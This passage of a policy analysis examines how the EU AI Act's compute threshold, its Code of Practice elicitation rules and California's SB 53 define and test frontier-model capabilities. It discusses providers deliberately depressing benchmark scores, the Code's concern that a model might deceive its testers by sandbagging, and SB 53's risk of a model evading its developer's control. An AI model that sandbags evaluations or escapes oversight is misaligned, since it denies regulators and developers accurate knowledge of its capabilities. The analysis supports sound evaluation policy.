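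Suppose a provider has used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and contests its classification. The provider submits scores 15 points below those of the leading models, from tests with no tools, one attempt per task and a small budget. The guidelines don't forbid such tests. The training total also helps the provider's case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this total is only twice the threshold. But the leading models' published scores may come from tests with tools and several attempts, in which case the 15-point gap might reflect weaker elicitation more than a weaker model.

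Under the existing rules, the Commission's best response would be to treat a score without its test conditions as insufficiently substantiated. It could ask the provider to rerun the tests with tools and a larger budget, and to test at least one leading model in the same way. The provider could hardly call this unfair, because it bears the burden of proof. But the Commission has not announced such a requirement in its guidelines, so a provider preparing its case cannot know how much elicitation will be enough. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The uncertainty is now more expensive, because fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

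### The 2026 amendments and an ageing threshold

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but did not change Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII, or the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. It mainly concerns other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk systems. The Commission can still adopt delegated acts on the thresholds, the benchmarks and the Annex XIII criteria, and Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months.

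The Commission seems more interested in revising the compute threshold than in defining a capability test. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, though it was uncertain whether this ruled out their adoption in 2026. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dated from 2023, and observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

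The Code of Practice was drafted with a much smaller group in mind, about 5 to 15 providers. There can be more models than providers, since one company may offer several, but a fixed threshold will still cover more companies as training becomes cheaper. Many of their models will be well behind the most advanced ones. Article 52(2) treats a successful rebuttal as exceptional, yet these providers could routinely argue, often truthfully, that their models do not match the most advanced ones. The Commission would then have to judge many sets of benchmark scores without common test conditions.

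A higher threshold would mean fewer of these disputes. But it would leave more models below the threshold, where the Commission expects no notification and heavy inference compute can partly make up for less training. Designation and the undefined words in Annex XIII would then matter more.

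## A proposed standard test for the EU definition

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a common test for high-impact capabilities. The test combines a model's scores on several public benchmarks into one number and compares it with the number for a chosen reference model. The three researchers wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which had set up a pool of 15 outside experts on the AI Act. The study does not state the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

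It is still the most concrete attempt so far to give "match or exceed" a meaning that a provider could check. It includes a worked example in which one of the strongest models ranks 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering.

### From benchmark scores to one number

The proposed basket has six benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short tasks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge, with ten options per question), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes), MATH-level-5 (the hardest problems in a standard mathematics set) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The other two are tests for agents: 50 software repairs from SWE-Bench-verified and a reduced version of MLE-Bench, which covers machine-learning engineering.

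Benchmarks in the basket should be diverse, public and affordable. As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues ask whether a benchmark costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. Excluding benchmarks that exceed either limit would rule out some of the most informative recent tests. For example, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median price.

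To combine the scores, the authors collected results for 33 models on the first four benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. They treat this sum, the first principal component, as a measure of general capability. With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it comes to:

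S = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here S is the overall score, and M, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval.

The threshold is the score of a reference model. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, but the paper calls this choice arbitrary and would leave the real one to the enforcement authority. So the formula does not determine how many models count as "the most advanced". Officials would still have to decide that by choosing the reference model.

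The formula does not require a model to match the leaders in every subject, or even in one, because strength in one subject makes up for weakness in another. For example, an extra point on GPQA-diamond offsets a loss of about 1.65 points on HumanEval. The four benchmarks have nearly equal weight once they are on a common scale, and the paper offers a plain average as a simpler alternative.

A single score also loses information. The first component accounts for 69 percent of the variation between the 33 models, and the remaining 31 percent includes much of what makes a model unusually good at one subject. A model with a mediocre overall score could therefore still be dangerous in biology. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that the established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the AI Act addresses. Recital 111 calls for benchmarks that predict those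 risks as well as capability, but the study of the 33 models attempts to measure only capability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues add a tiered screen so that weaker models don't have to be run through the full set of tests. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro is excluded. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that pass this step take the other benchmarks and receive an overall score. The percentages are illustrative, and the wording leaves unclear whether a model is excluded for missing either of the two minimums or only for missing both. Claude 3 Opus met the minimum on GPQA-diamond but not on MATH-level-5, although its overall score of 0.49 would have excluded it anyway. In the example, 11 of the 33 models meet all three minimums, and nine of those, including GPT-4o itself, reach the threshold.

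### The test conditions

The authors recommend that the regulator say exactly how to run each benchmark if providers are to test their own models. They suggest these conditions:

| Benchmarks | Prompt and tools | Temperature | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Chain of thought, no examples | 1 | One |
| GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5, HumanEval | Chain of thought, no examples | 1 | Average of three |
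| SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench subsets | A bash tool, a Python tool and an edit tool | Not specified | Not specified |

Chain of thought means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The bash tool lets an agent run commands on the computer, and the edit tool lets it change part of a file without rewriting the whole file.

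The protocol specifies far more than the Act or the Commission's guidelines do. Because it averages three runs, a provider cannot report only its worst run, and a model gets no credit for one lucky success. But the protocol sets no token limit for any benchmark. The paper suggests that the regulator could supply ready-made code in Inspect, an open-source testing framework. That code could include a token limit, though someone would still have to choose it.

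The agent tests are less tightly specified, although scaffolding and budgets affect their results more. Fifty tasks is also a small sample, so a model that can solve half of all such tasks could easily score anywhere from 36 to 64 percent in a single run.

### Whether relative differences are enough

Hobbhahn and colleagues say the agent tests do not need the best possible scaffolding, because they are meant to find relative differences between models rather than each model's maximum performance. They think scaffolding can be conservative as long as it does not fall too far behind the state of the art.

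This is a reasonable argument for a test of coverage, because Article 3(64) compares models with each other. If a plain scaffold lowered every model's score by ten points, including the reference model's, their order would stay the same. But the loss often differs between models. In Starace's experiment, scaffolding made far more difference to Claude Opus 4.7 than to GPT-5.5. If a regulator had used the simplest scaffold, the measured difference between those two models would have come largely from that choice.

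The same problem affects question-and-answer tests, which involve no scaffolding. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company's R1 model consistently did worse when the prompt included worked examples, so the protocol's ban on examples suits R1. But DeepSeek ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, while the protocol requires 1. Any fixed set of conditions will suit some models better than others. It will probably suit new kinds of model worst, because the conditions were written with older models in mind, and the new kinds are often the ones whose legal status matters most.

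### How DeepSeek-R1 came 31st

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It then created R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason at length, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In the study's example, V3 meets all three minimums and scores 1.83, well above the threshold. R1 scores −2.66 and fails at the first step.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Overall score |
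|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (the threshold) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 in the study | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, illustrative | 84.0% | 71.5% | 66.2% (V3's) | 88.4% (V3's) | 2.54 |

The paper acknowledges that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. It calls R1's elicitation "broken" and says that a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

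The last row is a rough estimate of R1's score with adequate elicitation. The first two figures come from DeepSeek's published tests, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two are V3's scores from the study. The calculation is 2.60 × 0.840 + 3.27 × 0.715 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25, which is about 2.54. That score would move R1 from 31st place to third, just ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini.

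This result is only illustrative, because it mixes two test set-ups. DeepSeek used the lower temperature and averaged 64 answers to each GPQA-diamond question. But V3 scored similarly in both set-ups, with 76.3 percent on MMLU-Pro in the study and 75.9 percent in DeepSeek's tests, and 55.1 and 59.1 percent on GPQA-diamond. These differences are too small to easily explain R1's gaps of 34 and 64 points. V3's mathematics score probably also understates R1's ability, since R1 got 97.3 percent on MATH-500, a broader set of problems, and V3 got 90.2 percent.

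R1's legal status would also depend on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview is, with a score of 2.79. The illustrative R1 would fall short if that score were the threshold. It would pass if it solved 77 percent of the MATH-level-5 problems, 11 points more than V3, which seems quite possible for a model trained to reason about mathematics.

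The tiered screen makes this kind of error harder to notice. R1's 7.1 percent on GPQA-diamond is an obvious warning, because guessing on its four-option questions would score about 25 percent. But under the tiered approach, R1 would have dropped out after scoring 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro and would never have taken GPQA-diamond. That MMLU-Pro score looks ordinary for a weak model and is almost the same as that of Google's small Gemma 2 9B. A model that wrongly passes the first step will face more tests, but one that wrongly fails it will not.

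Other rows look wrong too. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 80.5 percent on HumanEval but less than 3 percent on each of the other three benchmarks, and Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, beat GPT-4o on mathematics by 26 points. The authors filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates, which might explain some of these results. A regulator could catch many such errors by requiring testers to report how many questions the model left unfinished, and to raise the token limit before counting an unfinished answer as wrong.

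R1 also raises a legal question that the study does not address. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so V3 and R1 would apparently count as one model. In the example, that model is both well above the threshold and near the bottom of the table. It would be sensible to use the highest score that any version gets, but nobody has adopted a rule for this.

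### What the robustness tests cover

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much their ranking changes when the data change. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the benchmark scores gave a tau of 0.97, and doubling the noise gave 0.91. Leaving out any one of the four benchmarks gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93. The ranking changed fairly little even when they calculated the weights from only three models. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

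These tests show that the formula is robust to small random errors. They reveal little about the effect of poor elicitation, because the simulated noise has a mean of zero and raises scores as often as it lowers them. A token limit that is too low only lowers scores, and tends to lower all of a model's scores at once. R1 lost 34 points on MMLU-Pro, almost seven standard deviations even at the 5-point noise level, so the simulation would almost never produce such a drop. Leaving out a benchmark doesn't help either, because R1 did badly on all four.

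Kendall's tau is also the wrong measure for a legal threshold, because the law is concerned with how many models end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Moving R1 alone from third place to 31st would reverse its order with 28 other models, but the table contains 528 pairs of models, so tau would still be 0.89. This is close to the 0.91 that the paper describes as a small change in rank order.

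By that measure, even small errors can change whether a model passes. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark moves the overall score by about 0.13 (one standard deviation), and Mistral Large is only 0.05 below GPT-4o. Mistral Large would therefore pass a fixed threshold of 0.99 by chance in roughly a third of tests. Consistent under-elicitation has a larger effect because losses on the four benchmarks add up. A test that lowered V3's score by a little over 8 points on each benchmark would put it below the threshold, and just over 1 point would be enough for Qwen2.5-72B.

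A more useful robustness test would run the same models with several token limits, temperatures and scaffolds, and count how many cross the threshold. This would take more work than adding noise to a spreadsheet, but it would test the assumption the method relies on.

### Deliberately low scores

A provider that wants to avoid the stricter duties has a reason to score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways it could do this. It could make the model worse, either generally or on the benchmark where a worse result would lower the overall score most, or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly.

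They would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose cheating. The regulator could also keep some test questions hidden. To counter deliberate under-elicitation, they rely mainly on the detailed protocol, though they admit that agent tests leave more room for it. If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's results take precedence.

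This last rule is valuable because it can expose a provider that misreports its tests, which gives providers a reason to describe their methods truthfully. But it would not have corrected R1's score, because repeating the study's test with the same token limit would presumably have produced the same bad result. The rule would not reveal a poor test that was reported accurately, unless the protocol itself forbade that test. Letting the regulator raise the token limit when it repeats a test would solve much of this problem.

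The paper also predicts that reputation will discourage low scores, since customers may take a low score to mean a poor model. This probably works for a company that publishes only one set of results. But a provider could send the Commission scores from the bare protocol and advertise better ones from a more generous set-up, and both could be accurate. The Commission could at least compare them, and a gap like R1's would justify asking questions, though it would not prove cheating.

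### Ageing benchmarks and the Commission's response

Benchmarks stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for faulty questions. They thought HumanEval might already have stopped separating the leading models by May 2025, and MMLU-Pro might be close to saturation. They kept MMLU-Pro partly because they expected it to remain useful for longer under the protocol's simpler conditions. Its best results came from elaborate set-ups, such as giving the model 32 examples and taking the best of eight answers.

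A model with perfect scores on all four benchmarks would get 4.90 under the formula, and OpenAI's o3-mini already got 3.11 in the example. As models approach the maximum, their scores bunch together, and small differences in elicitation determine which models exceed the threshold. The models of late 2026 are so much stronger than o3-mini that the leaders' scores on these four benchmarks would probably be too close to separate them.

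Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want the benchmarks, threshold, set of covered models and test instructions updated every six months. They published in October 2025, so two updates would have fallen due by now. This schedule would be awkward if each update needed a delegated act, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which could take up half of every cycle. The Commission would need to put the general method in the delegated act and leave the details to a document it can revise more easily, if the AI Act allows that.

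The Commission does not appear to have adopted any of the proposal. The Joint Research Centre (2025) said that the expert pool's work had informed the Commission's guidelines, and the guidelines acknowledge the pool's advice. But they contain no basket of benchmarks, formula or test protocol. The Commission leaves such tools to future delegated acts, and until it adopts one, training compute alone determines whether a provider must notify the Commission.

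A delegated act based on the study could change which companies have to notify the Commission. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. R1's further training added comparatively little, so compute alone puts neither model in the stricter category. A benchmark trigger with GPT-4o as the reference would have covered V3, and also R1 if the testers had given it enough tokens.

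Meanwhile, a provider that contests its classification can use the study's protocol, which would be better than submitting scores without their test conditions. But the Commission has not promised to accept the protocol. A provider with a reasoning model should also state its token limit, which the protocol does not require.

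## The elicitation duty in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models in the Act's stricter category to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Article 55 does not set a token budget, a number of attempts or a list of tools.

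The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the missing detail. Its elicitation rules apply to full risk assessments. A signatory must complete one before releasing a model and repeat it if something materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The lighter tests that signatories run between full assessments need not meet the same standard.

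### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix suggests fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adapting the inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. It does not mention the number of attempts, which is the most obvious omission.

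This general duty is close to the best-effort reading, because a provider cannot use only ordinary prompts if researchers have found a better elicitation method. Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimum requirements.

Signatories must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". This wording is almost identical to the misuser reading. If those actors could write their own scaffolding, the provider's testers need scaffolding at least as good.

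Signatories must also match their elicitation to the model's expected use context, including its tools and scaffolding. Like the released-model reading, this requirement concerns how customers will use the model, but it also covers products the provider is only considering and any known use of similar models that the provider cannot rule out for its own. A company that releases a plain chat model, knowing that programmers build such models into coding agents, should therefore test it as a coding agent.

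State-of-the-art elicitation will usually satisfy both minimums, but the minimums are still useful when people disagree about what the state of the art is. For example, a provider might plausibly deny that an experimental scaffold is state of the art, but it could hardly deny that criminals can use a scaffold that anyone can download.

Appendix 3.3 separately requires signatories to test how well their safeguards work, including against people who try to get around them. In the Model Report they give the AI Office, signatories must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. The AI Office should therefore see results for both the released-model and best-effort readings, and a provider cannot present a model's refusal as a lack of ability.

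### Definitions that set the standard

The Code's glossary defines model elicitation as technical work that helps testers measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". The word "likely" roughly limits this work, since a provider need not pursue every conceivable improvement. But the definition does not specify who would attain the capabilities, or by when. Thousands of outside programmers might get a much better result in a year than the provider's own staff would get in a month of testing.

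"Best practice" means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A provider therefore cannot defend weak elicitation by showing that its competitors' elicitation is just as weak. If every large provider stopped its cyber tests at 10 million tokens, that might be best practice, but AISI has published results showing that models' performance keeps improving well past that point.

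The forefront is harder to identify. The AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own testers that covers fixing egregious failures, using external tools properly and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. It treats some of the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms. An official could check whether a provider had tried the standard techniques, but would struggle to show that the provider had not been creative enough.

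The Code's recitals also allow a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A model's failure on a test rarely does that, so this exception should apply mainly to models that are far too weak to be dangerous.

In the Code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, variants of these with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A provider therefore cannot base its risk assessment on the version that scores lowest, although nobody has settled which version's score counts for classification.

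### Access, computing and time

Good elicitation depends on the testers' access to the model. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give testers adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Testers may also need to see the model's reasoning and internal calculations.

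The computing budget must be large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but the appendix gives no figure. It does suggest a period of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Signatories must also provide enough engineering resources to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score. Such checks would have been a good safeguard against the unfinished answers that put R1 in 31st place.

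The same standards apply to signatories' own teams and to the independent outside evaluators they must normally use. If a signatory searches early and cannot find qualified outside evaluators, it can proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

In practice, outside evaluators have had much less time. AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes three access levels to make the Code's requirements more concrete, and matches each to one of the standards that the Code counts as "appropriate".

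| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching standard | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators have full access and can fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

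The levels would help a company and an evaluator agree on what "adequate" means. But AL1 looks too low for an evaluation under Appendix 3, because outside evaluators must also meet Appendix 3.2, which requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators with black-box access to a helpful-only version of the model could still learn a lot, but they could not use fine-tuning, one of the techniques Appendix 3.2 names.

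More access also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack, and that detailed outputs can reveal trade secrets about a model's design. They think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, legal agreements and the kinds of safeguards auditors use in other industries.

The European Commission plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code and to support a European evaluation capacity from 2027, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

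### The exemption for similar models

Appendix 2.2 of the Code lets a signatory classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The signatory must still run its own evaluations, but it no longer needs outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release.

The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant "light-weight benchmarks". The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

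The benchmarks must meet the Code's general rules for evaluations, so a signatory cannot rely on a badly run test. But light benchmarks usually consist of short tasks, which give a model little chance to benefit from a large token budget. Two models could get the same score on a set of security questions even if only one could keep up a 15-hour attack on a network.

In Hobbhahn and colleagues' flawed test, R1 scored below V3 on all four benchmarks, so it would have passed this part of the exemption with V3 as the reference model. But DeepSeek would have known that it had trained R1 to reason at length, and that difference should have ruled out the exemption. This safeguard depends on the provider recognising that such a change could make the model more dangerous.

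A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment. The provider must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Today's leading models are so much more capable than those older ones that the exemption probably helps smaller models most.

### Choices left to the provider

The Code ties the misuse actor to a risk scenario, but signatories write the scenarios themselves. They therefore also choose the actor's skill, money and patience, subject to a general requirement that the scenarios be appropriate. The Code does not specify how many attempts the actor gets or how long an attack lasts.

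Signatories also set the capability levels, called risk tiers, at which they need stronger protections. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and later improvements in capability. The Code does not specify the size of the margin. A provider might, for example, treat a model as having reached a tier once it scores within 10 points of it. In Starace's experiment, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by at least 14 points, which is more than that margin.

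The Code at least partly covers improvements in elicitation after a model's release. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include extra tools, more inference compute and material improvements in evaluation methods. If the signatory itself plans a change of this kind, such as giving customers a much larger token budget, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change.

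A new scaffold from an outside programmer is a harder case, as it is under the classification rules, but the example about evaluation methods seems broad enough to cover it. The Code requires the update within a "reasonable" time, so a dangerous model could stay on sale for weeks while its provider repeats the tests. It is also unclear how large an improvement must be before it undermines the earlier assessment.

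The AI Office could settle some of these points without rewriting the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows the Office to issue guidance on the Code's concepts. The experts who led the drafting urged it to do so continually, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Office met signatories in July 2026 to discuss the Code, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) lists monitoring after release among the safety topics, but not elicitation.

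### One cyberattack test, two attackers

Suppose a provider decides that a model reaches a risk tier if an attacker using it has a better than even chance of taking over at least one mid-sized company's network. The provider tests the version without safeguards on a simulated network. Each run costs $170, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

The provider could assume that the misuse actor is a lone criminal with little technical skill, $1,000 and a scaffold downloaded from the internet. In tests under these conditions, the model takes over the network in 1 of 20 runs. The criminal can afford five runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, so the model has not reached the tier under these assumptions.

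Alternatively, the provider could borrow the definition of an attacker from the Code's provisions on protecting model weights from theft. This attacker is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. Such a team could write better scaffolding and help the model when it got stuck. Suppose testers who imitate the team succeed in 4 of 20 runs. Ten runs would then have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success and cost only $1,700 in computing, so the model would reach the tier.

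Both choices are defensible. The Code's description of cyber risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers, which suggests testing for the lone criminal, and significantly increasing the potential impact of attacks, which suggests testing for the team. The best approach is to test both and act on the result that shows the greater risk.

Even then, the provider would choose the lone criminal's budget. With $2,400 instead of $1,000, the criminal could afford 14 runs and would have a 51 percent chance of success. The finding would change even though the model, the scaffold and the criminal's skill stayed the same.

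A small sample adds more uncertainty. After 1 success in 20 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 25 percent, which would give the criminal a 76 percent chance of at least one success in the original five runs. A provider should therefore run more tests or use a wide safety margin.

The stronger attacker makes the test stricter in only some respects. Under the borrowed definition, the team has no existing access to the target, so its test should start outside the network, whereas the lone criminal might have bought a stolen password. Ten professionals could also break into many companies without AI, so their success rate with the model overstates how much it helps them. To measure that help, the provider would need to compare teams with and without the model. The Code lists such comparisons, called human uplift studies, among its examples of evaluation methods.

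### How much testing is proportionate

A duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation could become very expensive, and EU law requires regulators' demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how to apply that principle to model evaluations. Several of them work at the AI Office, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) makes clear that their paper does not commit the Office.

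They argue that an evaluation must give useful information about the risk, that no less burdensome evaluation should be able to do so equally well, and that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. In their cyber example, a regulator might start by requiring HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that shows the model the sections of code containing planted flaws, and require the more realistic and expensive BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk. They reason that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed in the real world.

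This is a sensible way to save money if the cheap test uses good elicitation. HonestCyberEval makes the task easier, but its scaffold is a simple loop, which might itself cause a model to fail. Mougan and colleagues require the failure to be convincing and unambiguous, and R1's unfinished answers did not meet that standard. Early tests should therefore save money by using simpler tasks, while keeping token limits generous.

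### What developers have reported

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2.

| Developer and model | Reported elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cyber: flexible token limits, scaffolding and tools. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests: tools, up to five attempts, prompts revised after failures, and helpful-only versions |
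| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Cyber: tools and 12 attempts. Extra training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", without details of which tests used them |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber: scaffolding, tools and 10 to 50 attempts. AI research tasks: stated numbers and lengths of runs |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok 4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

Even the results of the three developers that reported their methods are hard to compare. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 46 percent chance of solving a task at least once in 12 attempts, and a 92 percent chance in 50. A reader who saw only the final scores might think the second came from a model much better at hacking.

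The five blank entries are not evidence that those companies broke the law. The companies may have run tests they did not report, and some had not signed the Code. Llama 4, Grok 4 and R1 came out before August 2025, and the European Commission gives providers of models released before that date until August 2027 to comply. R1 was also probably below the threshold, based on the compute estimate for V3.

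The Code requires each Model Report to the AI Office to explain how the provider elicited the model and how scores differed between test settings, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would probably reveal a fault as common as R1's unfinished answers, but would usually miss one that spoiled 5 percent of runs. The AI Office can ask for more. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

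These rules have not made results comparable. In October 2026 the research organisation GovAI found that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ (*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*). GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps someone with biological tasks. This would make differences in elicitation easier to see, but it would not fix weak tests.

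GovAI also found that evaluations mostly cover the public release and less consistently cover other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes for selected users. If a programme gives vetted biologists a version that refuses fewer requests, Appendix 3.2's requirement to match the expected use context should cover that version. Testing only the public version would not show what those biologists, or someone who stole one of their accounts, could do.

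The AI Office has started to commission its own tests. It chose a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to monitor CBRN risks from AI, and one member, SecureBio (2026), is developing the biological evaluations. If the Office ran the same tests on several models, it could compare the models without relying on each provider's choice of elicitation.

### Signatories and other providers

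The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the elicitation rules. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

If a provider signs the Code, the European Commission will focus on whether it follows the Code, though signing does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Providers that have not signed must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's in a "gap analysis", and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

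The elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2 is therefore likely to affect companies that have not signed the Code. Such a provider could decline to fine-tune its model for testing, but it would need to explain why its evaluation still reflects the state of the art, as Article 55 requires. It could argue that nobody else can fine-tune a model whose weights are secret. Meta could not have used that argument for Llama 4, because it published the weights.

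## Capability terms in the California, New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 has no elicitation rules comparable to the Code's. Its coverage depends on training compute, so elicitation matters only when a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must assess what its models can do. The developer may choose its own method but must publish it and then follow it. New York and Illinois have copied this arrangement with a few changes.

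A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations does not have this duty to assess capabilities. When it releases a model, it only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

### Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk

Section 22757.12(a)(2) of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

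The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

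- give expert-level assistance with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This wording doesn't specify tools, token budgets or attempts, but it does count against the released-model reading. The obvious danger of storing a model is that someone will steal its weights and remove the safeguards, and a test with safeguards on would reveal little about that risk. "Use" includes the developer's own use, and its staff may work with versions that refuse less than the public one. The order of the framework's contents also suggests testing without safeguards, because the developer assesses capabilities under paragraph (2) and then applies mitigations under paragraph (3) "based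 on the results". If the developer tested only with the mitigations in place, a low score might just show that the mitigations were working.

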